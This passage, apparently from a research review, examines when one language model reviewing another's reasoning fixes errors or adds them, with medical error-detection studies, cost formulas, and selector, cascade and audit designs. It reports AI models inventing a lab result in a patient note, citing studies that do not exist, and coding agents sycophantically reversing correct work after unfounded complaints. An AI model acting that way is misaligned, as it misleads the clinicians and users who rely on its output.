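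The evidence that stronger reasoning helps a reviewer is strongest for replacing a wrong answer with a correct one. A reviewer that is more accurate on its own has more correct answers to offer. Thinking increases that number and helps the reviewer keep its correct answers after reading a wrong draft. However, much of this benefit would also come from asking the reviewer to answer without the draft.

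Reasoning training also seems to help a reviewer locate and explain an error when it is told that the draft is wrong, as in the time-series experiment. When it isn't told, the early tests give conflicting results. A higher-tier model probably finds more faults, but Song's results suggest that it also raises more objections that someone has to check.

It is less clear that any kind of strength makes a reviewer better at leaving right answers alone. The Qwen models with thinking on almost never changed a right answer, but they were reviewing mathematics problems that were easy for them. The weakest of Tanveer's three reviewers did no damage because it accepted nearly everything, so a low damage rate alone doesn't show that a reviewer is strong. Finding out whether a stronger model will spoil good work still requires testing it on drafts that are mostly right.

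## What has been found in medicine and other applied fields?

In medicine, most documents are already correct, and an error that a reviewer adds could harm a patient. Yet few studies in medicine or other applied fields have a stronger model review another model's chain of thought. Most have a model review its own answer, choose between several models' answers, or look for errors in text that people wrote. Tang and Lin, whose experiment included medical questions, counted both corrected errors and new errors. Most of the other studies report only accuracy, or only the errors a model found.

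### Medical exam questions

In *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini review their own reasoning. Each model wrote a chain of thought and an answer, then was told to check both for factual errors and logical flaws. If it reported none, the process stopped. Otherwise it wrote new reasoning and a new answer, for up to ten rounds.

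| Test | Model | Right before review | Right after review | Change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US licensing exam (MedQA, 1,273 questions) | GPT-4o | 87.8% | 88.8% | +13 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 74.8% | 76.0% | +15 |
| Spanish specialist exams (HeadQA, 244 questions) | GPT-4o | 91.4% | 90.6% | −2 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 79.1% | 79.1% | 0 |
| Questions on research abstracts (PubMedQA, 500 questions) | GPT-4o | 70.8% | 69.0% | −9 |
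| | GPT-4o-mini | 71.6% | 69.6% | −10 |

The researchers wanted to know whether review corrects errors or introduces them, but they reported only accuracy. The break-even condition still allows a rough inference. On MedQA, 87.8% of GPT-4o's drafts were right, so it had to be about 7.2 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one to keep its accuracy from falling. Its ratio was slightly higher than that. On PubMedQA, it needed a ratio of only 2.4 and fell short.

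Any of these changes could be due to chance, and we can't test them without the counts of fixed and spoiled answers. A net gain of 13 would be significant if the model had fixed 14 answers and spoiled one, but not if it had fixed 53 and spoiled 40. GPT-4o also accepted more than 85% of its answers on each test at the first review, so it had few opportunities to fix or spoil them.

Zhan, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Let Large Language Models Judge Each Other*, used the same three tests but had different models judge one another's chains of thought. Five open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters each answered the question, then scored every chain from 0 to 5 for the correctness of its answer and the soundness of its reasoning. The system used the answer from the highest-scoring chain, without editing any of the chains.

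With peer review, the best group of four models averaged 82.0% over the three tests, compared with 77.7% for gpt-oss-20b, the best single model, and 78.8% for the best majority vote. Part of the gain over gpt-oss-20b arises because different models do best on different tests. On PubMedQA, for example, Llama-3.1-8B alone scored 75.4% and gpt-oss-20b scored 70.6%. Using the best single model for each test would have given an average of 79.3%, about 2.7 points below the peer-review group. That group's score may also be inflated because it was the best of 26 groups on the same questions, though all five models together did nearly as well (81.4%).

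This study also reports only accuracy, so it is unclear how often the scoring replaced a right answer from gpt-oss-20b with a wrong one from another model. The judges could not introduce new answers, so they could neither add a new wrong answer nor supply the right one when every model had missed it. With five models, the method takes 30 model calls per question, compared with five for a majority vote.

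### Errors planted in clinical notes

MEDEC is a collection of 3,848 clinical texts, most of them adapted from medical exam questions and the rest from hospital notes. Each text is either correct or contains one error planted by clinically trained annotators. In one example, the diagnosis is given as aortic stenosis, but the examination suggests hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. The model has to determine whether a text contains an error and, if so, find the sentence and correct it. Research on correcting clinical notes relies mainly on MEDEC, according to *MedErrBench* (2026), which offers a multilingual alternative.

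*A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on MEDEC's 925 test notes, 475 of which contained an error. In the main comparison, the prompt included ten worked examples, either picked at random or chosen for their similarity to the note.

| Model | Examples | Planted errors caught | Correct notes flagged | Verdicts right |
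|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Random | 67% | 24% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | Similar | 67% | 21% | 72.9% |
| GPT-5 | Random | 96% | 55% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5 | Similar | 95% | 48% | 74.1% |

GPT-4.1 is the only model for which Ahmed and colleagues report the share of correct notes flagged. GPT-5's share can be calculated from its overall accuracy and the share of errors it caught, and the same calculation reproduces the published figures for GPT-4.1.

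With random examples, the two models were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5 caught nearly every error and also flagged more than half of the correct notes. If 950 of 1,000 notes were correct, then at the rates measured with similar examples, GPT-5 would flag about 47 of the 50 wrong notes and 456 correct ones, while GPT-4.1 would flag about 34 wrong notes and 200 correct ones. Ahmed and colleagues consider GPT-5 especially valuable where a missed error matters more than a false alarm, but that holds only if someone has time to check about ten flags for every real error.

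The study does not report a correction rate. It scores a rewritten sentence by its similarity to a reference correction. Correct notes have no reference correction, so needless edits to them do not lower the score.

Some of the apparent false alarms may be fair objections to poorly labelled notes, but poor labels do not seem to explain most of them. *MedRECT* (Iwase, Okuyama and Iwasawa, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to screen the 597 test notes that came from exam questions and removed 139 of them, most often because it was unclear whether a statement was wrong. One note labelled correct gave a patient's height as "5 ft 40 in". GPT-5's published scores on the remaining notes imply that it still flagged between 44% and 50% of the correct ones.

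One correct note describes a woman with muscle weakness and a rash who is diagnosed with dermatomyositis, an inflammatory muscle disease, after two routine blood tests come back normal. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 both rewrote the sentence to include elevated muscle enzymes. Doctors do look for these in dermatomyositis, but the original sentence included no such result. If a hospital applied the edit automatically, the patient's record would contain an invented lab result.

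Iwase and colleagues also compared Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off. With thinking on, the model found the right sentence for 83.5% of errors in the English notes, up from 73.3%, and for 72.5% in a separate set based on Japanese licensing exams, up from 48.0%. Its F1 score for judging whether an English note contained an error rose only from 0.704 to 0.740, and flagging every note would have scored 0.693. These scores do not show whether thinking reduced false alarms.

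When the researchers trained the same model for the task, it located 91% of the errors in the full set of exam-based notes, compared with 77% and 65% for two physicians. But it correctly judged whether a note contained an error only 62% of the time, compared with 81% and 69% for the physicians. The researchers attribute its lower accuracy to false alarms.

### Real errors in radiology reports

*Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on errors that radiologists had made in routine practice at one hospital. DeepSeek-R1 found 89% of the 1,431 errors in the main test, more than any of the other seven, but the researchers had refined their prompts on 100 reports from that test. They also compared the two best models with human readers on a separate set of 200 reports, half of them free of errors.

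| Reader | Errors found | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80% | 4% |
| Senior radiologists | 78% | 0% |
| Junior radiologists | 80% | 1% |
| Doctors in other specialties | 66% | 13% |
| Readers without medical training | 38% | 17% |

An experienced radiologist judged 95% of DeepSeek-R1's suggested corrections to be accurate, and 91% of Claude's.

DeepSeek-R1 is older than GPT-5, so its far lower false-alarm rate probably has more to do with the task and the instructions than with the model. The task was closer to proofreading than to checking a diagnosis. Zhou and colleagues limited the search to five types of error, such as omitted content or a mismatch in the location of a finding, and excluded misdiagnoses and any error that someone could confirm only by looking at the images again. They also prohibited changes to the report's contents.

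The reference labels may also favour DeepSeek-R1. A junior radiologist marked the errors first, then DeepSeek-R1 and other models suggested more, and a senior radiologist made the final decision. An error that DeepSeek-R1 could recognise was therefore more likely to be labelled. Even so, DeepSeek-R1 found only 10 of the 19 cases in which a report contained something that should not have been there, while the best radiologists found 17.

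### One model checking another's findings

In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* (Knauer, Greß and colleagues, 2026), one model reviewed another's list of suspected errors, not its chain of thought. Gemini 2.5 Pro read 28 recently updated German guidelines on cancer and blood diseases and listed possible errors. OpenAI's o4-mini-high then verified and filtered the list, and the researchers checked the results by hand.

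The two models found a median of 16.5 errors of language or form per guideline. They also found content errors in most guidelines. One was a faulty formula for the Sokal score, which doctors use to estimate risk in chronic myeloid leukaemia. The faulty formula could have classed a high-risk patient as low-risk and changed the first treatment. Each guideline cost less than $0.50 to process and took a person 10 to 15 minutes to check.

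The study does not show what the second model contributed, which may have been to remove many of Gemini's false alarms or to discard real errors Gemini had found. Knauer and colleagues also did not reread the guidelines in full, so how many errors both models missed is unknown. They acknowledge that Gemini's list may have anchored the second model.

In another part of the study, the same two models drafted an update to a guideline on a rare group of lymphomas. The o4-mini-high draft gave 26 specific trial results, of which only 16 were right, and cited 12 studies that did not exist. Yet the same model was 99% accurate when it extracted facts from one named study at a time. Knauer and colleagues conclude that current models are better at critiquing guidelines than at writing them. If so, a reviewer that rewrites a long document is likely to add many more errors than one that only lists suspected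 faults.

### Feedback on statistics exams

Teachers also use models to judge students' reasoning. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, examined 2,389 pieces of feedback that GPT-4 wrote on 70 students' answers in a mock exam. Although GPT-4 had the instructor's solutions, 167 of its responses (7.0%) contained an error.

| Student's answer | Pieces of feedback | With an error | Share |
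|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1,151 | 30 | 2.6% |
| Wrong | 1,238 | 137 | 11.1% |

The students did not revise their answers, so these shares do not measure how often GPT-4's feedback would lead to corrected or damaged answers. The errors ranged from a mistranslated word to a false explanation of a statistical concept. In some cases, GPT-4 rejected correct answers. One question asked what a regression coefficient of 0.3021 meant for holiday spending. Ten students correctly answered that spending rises by 0.3021 euros for each extra euro of income, but GPT-4 told them that the answer was 30 cents. The instructor's solution gave "30 cents", and the question did not specify a unit or how to round.

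Most of the feedback errors came from a few questions. Two of the 38 questions accounted for at least 64 of the 167 errors, while 13 questions had none. In one, GPT-4 kept using a table from an earlier question, and in the other, it treated a yes/no variable for having children as the number of children. An instructor could catch many of these errors by reading a few of GPT-4's responses to each question before students see them.

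Herklotz and colleagues worry most about errors that students would not notice. A student who wrote 0.3021 euros can see that 30 cents is nearly the same, but a beginner has little reason to doubt a fluent explanation that confuses two types of variable.

### When a new error costs more than a missed one

Zhang's weighted version of the break-even condition covers cases where a new error is worse than an uncorrected one. Suppose that an uncorrected error costs 1 and a new error costs k. With draft accuracy a, correction rate r and damage rate d, corrections save (1 − a)r per draft and new errors cost kad. Review therefore lowers the total cost when:

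(1 − a)r > kad

Review breaks even when the draft accuracy a equals r/(r + kd), which falls as k rises. The largest k at which review is still worthwhile is (1 − a)r/(ad), which is the number of corrections divided by the number of new errors.

The radiology results can supply the rates for an example, under these assumptions:

- A hospital produces 1,000 reports, and 50 of them contain one error each.
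- The reviewer finds 83% of the errors, and 95% of its corrections are right, so r is about 79%.
- It changes 3% of the right reports, and every such change makes the report wrong, so d is 3%.
- The hospital applies all changes automatically.

The reviewer would then fix about 39 reports and spoil about 28. The table gives the net benefit, measured in uncorrected errors.

| Cost of a new error (k) | Net benefit per 1,000 reports | Break-even draft accuracy |
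|---|---|---|
| 1 | +11 | 96% |
| 3 | −46 | 90% |
| 10 | −246 | 72% |

Review is worthwhile only if a new error is less than about 1.4 times as harmful as a missed one. If only one in four of the unnecessary changes made a report wrong, that limit would rise to about 5.5. If only 1% of the reports contained an error, review would do net harm even if new and missed errors were equally harmful, because it would correct about 8 reports and introduce errors into about 30.

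The false-alarm rate is also uncertain. The 3% probably represents three of the 100 error-free reports, so the true rate could plausibly be between 1% and 8%. Under the original assumptions, the limit on k is about 4 at a 1% rate and 0.5 at an 8% rate.

A wrong report may harm a patient in the same way whoever introduced the error, which would suggest a value of k near 1, but two considerations favour a value above 1. First, an automatic change comes after the radiologist has finished reading, so an error it introduces may be harder to catch. Second, errors can differ in seriousness. Only 56% of those in the main radiology test were clinically significant, so a reviewer might correct minor slips and add a false finding.

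Zhou and colleagues plan a system in which the model highlights a possible error and suggests a change, which the radiologist then accepts, alters or rejects. Under the same assumptions, the radiologist would see about 70 flags per 1,000 reports, about 41 of them for real errors. A false alarm would mainly take up the radiologist's time, unless the radiologist accepted a bad suggestion.

A difference in how harmful new errors and missed errors are can also decide a close case. The contract question-answering system discussed earlier in connection with break-even fixed and spoiled almost the same number of answers. For a law firm that considers a new error even slightly worse than a missed one, its repair step would do more harm than good.

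### Why rates in practice may differ

About half of the notes in MEDEC's test set contain an error, while the radiology example assumed 5%. A reviewer's false-alarm rate doesn't necessarily depend on how common errors are, but the prompt can make errors seem more or less likely. Ahmed and colleagues told the model that the text either was correct or contained one error, and more than half of the notes available as worked examples contained one. The same model might flag fewer correct notes if its examples were mostly correct, but it might also miss more errors.

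Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. Zhou and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 on 148 errors that they inserted into English reports and on a smaller set of real errors in Chinese reports. It found 94% of the inserted errors and 83% of the real ones. Just over half of that difference arises because the English set contained more of the error types that the model found easily. With the Chinese mix of types, it would have found about 88%. The rest may be due to the language, the style of the reports or the planting itself.

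A planted error usually conflicts with something else in the text, so a reviewer has a way to find it. But if a doctor records the wrong dose or overlooks something on a scan, the report may still be consistent, and no reviewer can reliably catch the error from the text alone. A detection rate based only on errors visible in the text therefore overstates the share of all errors that a hospital could expect to catch.

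The choice of test cases can also shift the results in the other direction. For the Japanese part of MedRECT, Iwase and colleagues ran 11 model configurations on each candidate text and kept only the texts that between one and seven of them handled correctly, which removed both the easiest and the hardest cases. A reviewer might catch a larger share of ordinary errors than of the errors in this test set.

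Exam questions also differ from practice because they supply the facts needed for an answer and have one accepted solution, while a real patient may have several acceptable treatments. One of the Japanese cases concerns a woman with advanced cancer who says she wants to end it all. In the reference correction, the doctor acknowledges her distress and asks about her feelings. GPT-5 suggested assessing her risk of suicide. Iwase and colleagues consider this defensible, but its wording would score poorly against the reference. Models may also have seen public exam questions during training.

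Two physicians who both read 242 of the MEDEC notes agreed only 69% of the time on whether a note contained an error. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 models on 30 medical tests, including MEDEC, and report that some newer models have the knowledge to correct poor reference answers. A study that scores answers against the reference would count such a correction as an error.

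The people who wrote or altered the notes and radiology reports also make different mistakes from a language model. Another model's chain of thought may contain errors that the reviewer would make itself, and fluent reasoning that leads the reviewer to accept them. The rates measured on these documents are therefore weak evidence of how the same reviewer would treat a model's medical reasoning.

A hospital would need to measure the damage rate on a large sample of its own mostly correct documents. If 99% of reports were right and the reviewer corrected 79% of the wrong ones, the benefit and harm of review would balance at a damage rate of 0.8% if new and corrected errors mattered equally, and at 0.27% if a new error mattered three times as much. By the rule of three, ruling out a damage rate above 0.27% would take about 1,100 correct reports with no new errors in any of them, and the radiology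 comparison had only 100 correct reports.

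## When should a reviewer be allowed to change an answer?

Someone with two models can have the stronger one answer alone, or have both answer separately and use a program to pick one of the answers, instead of letting one model rewrite the other's work. They can also accept a reviewer's change only when a confidence score, a test or a person supports it.

Zhang and Shrestha compared several of these designs on their 48 pairs of open models. The last row of the table uses JEV, a closed commercial model that reads both answers and returns the probability that each is right, without writing any text. Computation is each model's size multiplied by the number of tokens it reads and writes, relative to using the stronger model alone.

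| Design | Accuracy compared with the stronger model alone | Wrong although both models were right alone | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model alone | – | 0% | 1.0 |
| Stronger model reviews the weaker | −3.0 points | 1.9% | 2.8 |
| Weaker model reviews the stronger | −1.6 points | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Both answer, a trained selector picks | +1.2 points | 0% | 1.9 |
| Both answer, JEV picks | +4.1 points | 0% | 1.9, plus a fee |

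Choosing between the two models' separate answers avoids errors on questions that both had solved, but it misses the 2.9% of questions that were solved only when the stronger model reviewed the other's reasoning.

### Sending the question straight to the stronger model

Using the stronger model alone costs least, and on average it beats review in both directions. But when drafts already exist, replacing them with the stronger model's answers loses more correct answers than some other methods do. The table below applies Zhang and Shrestha's average rates to 1,000 drafts by the weaker model, about half of which are correct.

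| | Wrong drafts fixed | Right drafts lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace every draft with the stronger model's own answer | 182 | 76 | +106 |
| Let the stronger model review the drafts | 113 | 37 | +76 |

Replacing the drafts produces more right answers than reviewing them, but loses twice as many right drafts. Replacement makes 69 more corrections and 39 more new errors, so review is better if a new error matters more than about 1.8 times as much as an uncorrected one (69/39). If a new error matters more than about three times as much, leaving the drafts alone is best.

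A cascade is a cheaper variant that keeps the weaker model's answer when some signal suggests it is reliable. It sends the other questions to the stronger model, which answers without seeing the draft. If the weaker model costs a fraction s as much per question as the stronger one, and a fraction e of the questions go to the stronger model, the average cost per question is s + e times the stronger model's.

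*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) used cascades to score students' work and came close to the larger models' accuracy. The small Claude model passed 7% of its decisions to the larger model, and the small GPT model passed on 47%. If each small model cost a fifth as much as the large one, the cascades would cost 27% and 67% as much as using the large model alone. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) points out that the saving disappears when most tasks are hard, because the user pays for the small model's failures as well as the large model. At the same prices, a cascade would cost more than the large model alone if the small model passed on more than 80% of the questions.

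The signal can come from a model other than the one that wrote the answer. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), a second model reads the answer once, without generating any text, and assigns a probability to each word. Low probabilities indicate a likely error.

A signal can be good at detecting the weaker model's errors and still do little to improve the final answers. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) explains that passing a question to the next model helps only if the first model is wrong and the next one is right, and that a signal may mostly pick out questions that are hard for both. Passing a question on can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) calls this harmful escalation and notes that measuring it requires the answer key.

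### How the selector picks an answer

Zhang and Shrestha's selector uses two model calls, the same number as review, but neither model sees the other's work:

1. Both models answer the question separately, from the same prompt.
2. A program describes each answer in numbers. They include the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote, the length of the answer, and whether the program could find a final answer in it. The program also notes whether the two answers agree, and the length and sometimes the subject of the question.
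3. Two small statistical models, a logistic regression and a set of decision trees, estimate from these numbers how likely each answer is to be right. The selector averages their estimates.
4. The selector returns the weaker model's answer only if that answer has the higher estimate. The stronger model wins ties.

The selector compares the estimates without evaluating the argument itself, so if they were 55% for the stronger model's answer and 60% for the weaker model's, it would return the weaker model's answer.

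The researchers trained a separate selector for each pair of models. In mathematics and general knowledge, they trained it on 1,000 questions with known answers and tested it on 1,500 others. The code and reasoning sets were smaller, so the researchers trained on four fifths of the questions, tested on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every question had been used for testing.

On average, the selector was 4.2 points more accurate than review by the stronger model and cost 0.69 times as much. It was significantly better in 34 of the 48 pairs and significantly worse in none. The saving depends on token prices. Writing a token usually costs more than reading one, and if it costs four times as much, the selector costs 0.89 times as much as review.

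The selector's advantage over the stronger model alone is much smaller. The gain of 1.2 points was significant in 19 pairs, but the average gain of 0.5 points in code could be due to chance. Always choosing the better of the two answers would have gained 7.6 points, so the selector achieved only about 15% of the possible gain.

Getting that small gain nearly doubles what the user would pay for the stronger model alone. This is partly because the weaker model, meaning the less accurate one, is sometimes the larger of the two. In one pair, the weaker model was Mistral-Small-24B and the stronger was Qwen3-4B, which is about a sixth of its size. A small weaker model would add less to the cost.

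The selector picked the right answer on 79% of the mathematics and knowledge questions that exactly one model had solved. The stronger model got 73% of them right alone and about 75% in the three-call design described earlier, where it saw both solutions.

### What the selector needs

The selector needs questions with known answers. Zhang and Shrestha also tried a rule that does not need them, which returns the answer whose tokens had the higher average probability. It scored 3.7 points below the stronger model alone, and was significantly worse in 24 pairs and better in none. One likely reason is that the two models' probabilities are not on the same scale, so the rule chooses an overconfident model's answers too often.

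Zhang and Shrestha argue that needing labels is no extra burden, since a user already needs them to find out which model is stronger. This is true when the two models are close. When they are 30 or 40 points apart, a few dozen labeled questions would show which is better, but the selector's decision trees use more than 100 measurements and need far more examples. The selector also needs token probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide.

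JEV needs no labelled questions from the user. Zhang and Shrestha showed it the two answers to each question in both orders and averaged the results, for a fee of $0.04 to $0.21 per 1,000 questions. Its choices beat the stronger model alone in 42 of the 48 pairs. The gain was 5.5 points in general knowledge but only 2.0 in code. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *JEV-as-a-Judge*. JEV came within three points of OpenAI's GPT-6 where a judge could tell the verdict directly from the text, but fell behind where the judge had to work it out, as in mathematics, code and logic.

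### Accepting a change only above a threshold

A system that does let a reviewer rewrite drafts can still be selective about which ones. The break-even condition for a whole set of drafts also works for a single draft, if a is the probability that this draft is right and r and d are the chances that review would fix or spoil it. *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) adds the price of the extra call, c, expressed in the same units as accuracy. Revision is then worthwhile when:

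(1 − a)r − ad > c

Nobody knows these probabilities for a new question, so a threshold rule estimates them from signals available at the time. Zhang tested such rules on open models that revised their own answers. The signals come from the first answer alone: the model's confidence in its yes-or-no or numeric answer, the probabilities of its tokens, whether the answer had the required format, and whether the text broke off early. The rule runs before the model writes a revision, so skipping a revision also saves money.

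A statistical model learns from labelled questions which signals go with corrections and which with new errors. To set the threshold, the latest version of Zhang's program splits the training questions into parts and predicts the outcomes in each part with a model trained on the others. It chooses the threshold from these predictions and keeps it fixed for the test questions. Choosing it on the test questions would make the rule look better than it is.

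The table shows the corrections lost and the new errors avoided by using the rule instead of accepting every revision. Corr2Cause is a set of questions about whether correlations support a causal claim.

| Model and questions | Corrections lost | New errors avoided | Lost per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 12 of 381 | 20 of 44 | 0.6 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 15 of 96 | 23 of 40 | 0.7 |
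| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 22 of 213 | 19 of 49 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 3 of 130 | 1 of 44 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 163 of 301 | 17 of 50 | 9.6 |

If new errors and corrections matter equally, the rule helps when the value in the last column is below 1, as it is in the first two rows. If a new error matters twice as much, the rule helps when the value there is below 2, which is also true of the third row. In the last row, the rule discarded more than half of the corrections to prevent 17 errors.

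These numbers are all the changes that revision would have made minus the changes the rule accepted. Zhang warns that the two sets of totals may not cover the same questions, although in all five rows the difference is consistent with the published accuracies. Zhang also calls the results exploratory, because some may come from an earlier version of the program that set its threshold differently.

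Results varied as widely elsewhere. On BoolQ, accepting every revision lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while using the rule raised it to 86.0%. On Corr2Cause, accepting every revision would have raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the rule left it at 56.1%. Zhang's system also chose, for each model and task, whether to keep every draft, revise every draft or use the rule. Its choice was still less accurate than the original drafts in 10 of 82 cases.

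### Predicting the effect of a revision

*Return or Revise?* (Kashani Motlagh, Gwinnup and colleagues, 2026) has a cleaner design and far more data. Llama-3.1-8B answered factual questions from memory, then revised its answers after reading five Wikipedia passages. Revision raised accuracy by 6 to 10 points, depending on the search method, but it also changed about 3% of all answers from right to wrong. For example, when asked for Henry VIII's second wife, the model first answered Anne Boleyn. It then read a passage that confirmed this but also mentioned Anne of Cleves, and it changed its answer to Anne of Cleves.

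The researchers trained a copy of the model to read the question, the draft and the passages, and to predict whether revision would correct the answer or introduce a new error. The system revised only when the predicted chance of a correction exceeded the predicted chance of a new error by a set margin. They chose that margin using separate questions.

On 25,870 test questions, the rule kept 94% to 96% of the corrections but still let through 38% to 46% of the new errors. It lost roughly 0.2 to 0.4 corrections for each new error it avoided, and it scored 1.1 to 1.3 points higher than revising every answer. Training took about 135,000 labelled examples. Asking the model how likely its draft was to be right gained less than 0.1 points.

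The passages contributed most to the rule's gain, which fell to about 0.2 points when the researchers hid them from the rule. The draft alone is a limited guide to what revision will do, because there may be no useful evidence for a question that looks doubtful, and a draft that looks safe may be paired with a misleading passage.

Kashani Motlagh and colleagues also tested a simpler design, in which the model wrote a fresh answer from the passages without seeing its draft, and a trained program chose between the two. This was about 2 points more accurate than choosing between the draft and its revision, and about 4 points more accurate with another model, OLMo 3 7B. Adding the revision as a third option brought no significant gain. For Llama, the fresh answers were less accurate overall than the revisions, but they were right more often where the draft was wrong. The result agrees with Zhang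 and Shrestha's, although here one model wrote all the answers.

A confidence threshold can also be used to choose between judges. Li and colleagues accepted JEV's verdict when its confidence was above a preset threshold, and sent the other cases to GPT-6. On 1,610 pairs of responses, this combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much.

### Asking for evidence from outside

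Disagreement between models that worked separately is a somewhat more independent warning than a confidence score, which still comes from a model. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different companies solve each of 500 competition mathematics problems once, without seeing one another's work. All four agreed on 85% of the problems, and 99.5% of those shared answers were right. A system could accept those answers and review only the rest.

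Agreement was much weaker evidence of a correct answer in other subjects. When all four models agreed, they were right 76.9% of the time on the GPQA science questions and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test with up to ten options per question. The published shares imply that they agreed on only 26 of the 198 GPQA questions and were wrong on six of those. The panel scored only 37% on GPQA overall, far below the 90% that Gemini 3 Flash reached alone in the experiment by Ning and colleagues, so the set-up may have hurt the models' performance.

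Liu found that some of the shared errors came from a common habit, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question required a different one. Checking whether answers agree would not reveal such errors.

Running programs is a better way to compare them than reading them. Liu ran the models' programs on the same inputs and counted two programs as agreeing if their outputs matched. Programs passed hidden tests 95.2% of the time when all of them agreed and 52.9% when they did not. This check requires test inputs but not the correct outputs.

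A failing test is also a much better reason to change a program than a reviewer's objection. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) gave coding agents mistaken complaints that named no failing case. The agents reversed themselves on 12.2% of the requirements their code already met (744 of 6,074). Their confidence fell about as much on correct work as on incorrect work, so the complaints did not help them find faults.

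When the agents first recorded a checklist of their claims and then followed a rule about when to revise, they reversed themselves on only one of the 6,130 requirements that the code met. The checklist did not work without the rule. The count of reversals excludes requirements that the code failed to meet, so an agent that refused every change would do equally well on it.

Tests are more useful for justifying a change than for approving a draft. For the command-line agents described at the start, a reported error was strong evidence of a fault, but a pass was only weak evidence that the solution was correct.

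Where no test exists, a person can settle disagreements between models. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), three models labelled 825 remarks that experts had already labelled. The more the models disagreed, the less accurate their majority label was, so experts are most useful in the cases where models disagree. Models from different companies disagreed more often than models from the same company, which makes them better for finding these cases.

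Having a person review the disagreements may take considerable work, though. Zhang and Shrestha's paired models differed in correctness on about 26% of the questions, so a person would have to check at least that many. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) also found that models disagree most about texts that divide human readers, so one person's judgment may not settle which answer is correct in those cases.

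### Testing a reviewer on answers that differ

All these designs need a test on the user's own questions, and verified answers are often the expensive part. Bui and Mai describe an audit that obtains a verified answer only where it could affect the choice, which is whether to keep the drafts or use one reviewer's final answers for the whole batch. If two options give the same answer to a question, verifying it can't help choose between them, because they score the same whatever the correct answer is.

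The audit keeps track of how far each option could still fall behind a rival:

rival's largest possible lead = its lead on the checked questions + the number of unchecked questions on which the two differ

The user sets a margin, and the audit can stop as soon as there is an option that no other option could beat by more than that margin. Bui and Mai illustrate this with two reviewers, four questions and a margin of zero.

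| Question | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | not bought |
| 2 | B | C | B |
| 3 | A | B | not bought |
| 4 | D | D | not bought |

The two reviewers give different answers to questions 2 and 3, so before any key is checked, either could lead by two. The key to question 2 puts reviewer 1 ahead by one. Reviewer 2 can gain at most one point on question 3, so reviewer 1 will win or tie, and the audit can choose reviewer 1 after checking only one key. If the key to question 2 had been D, both reviewers would have been wrong and the audit would have needed another key.

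With more than two options, the audit next buys the key predicted to narrow the most threatening leads. A poor prediction can raise the cost but doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the stopping rule allows for every possible value of the missing keys.

Bui and Mai tested the audit on four models that reviewed one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. With 700 questions and a margin of seven answers, the audit needed 223 answer keys on average. Obtaining keys in random order took 599, or 250 when skipping questions where the options agreed. Most of the saving therefore comes from skipping those questions, which is easy to do without the audit.

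They then applied the chosen options to 1,000 new questions. Using the audit to choose gave 79.69% accuracy, compared with 76.75% when they picked the reviewer with the best solo accuracy, a gain of 2.94 points (95% interval 1.5 to 4.4). For example, when GPT-5.4-mini wrote the drafts, they kept the drafts unchanged based on the audit, and accuracy was 80.3%. Choosing by solo accuracy led them to use a reviewer that lowered it to 75.5%.

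The gain comes from testing reviewers on the job they will do, as the earlier comparison of Haiku-4-5 and GPT-5.4-mini would suggest. Planning the order for opening keys did not improve the choices, since opening all 700 gave 79.98%. In the experiment with tables of forecasts, the audit did no better than solo accuracy. When the options also included the reviewers' own separate answers, the choices averaged 80.30%, so a single model working alone was slightly better on average than the best available review.

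A user who worries about new errors can check every answer the reviewer changed. This gives exact counts of corrections and new errors in the batch, because both require a changed answer. The counts apply only to that batch, and by the rule of three, a small batch may not rule out a harmful damage rate even if it contains no new errors.

### Errors on which everyone agrees

The audit saves money by skipping questions on which all the options give the same answer, so it cannot show how many of those answers are wrong. Bui and Mai demonstrate this with 48 reports on electricity demand in Singapore. For each report, a model had calculated the average forecasting error and then quoted a figure. The two options were to publish the quoted figure or to copy the latest result of the calculation.

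The two figures differed in only five reports, and both were wrong in all five, so checking those five was enough to show that the two options were equally accurate. Bui and Mai then recalculated all 48 reports and found that each option was right in only eight. The figures matched in 43 reports, but were wrong in 35 of them.

*Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) found a milder case of the same problem when three models diagnosed students' mistakes in mathematics tutoring. The models agreed with one another more than any of them agreed with the human experts, and their consensus matched the experts' labels no better than the best single model did.

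The remedy is to check a random sample of the agreements as well. In the Singapore reports, checking three of the 43 would have had a more than 99% chance of exposing at least one shared error.
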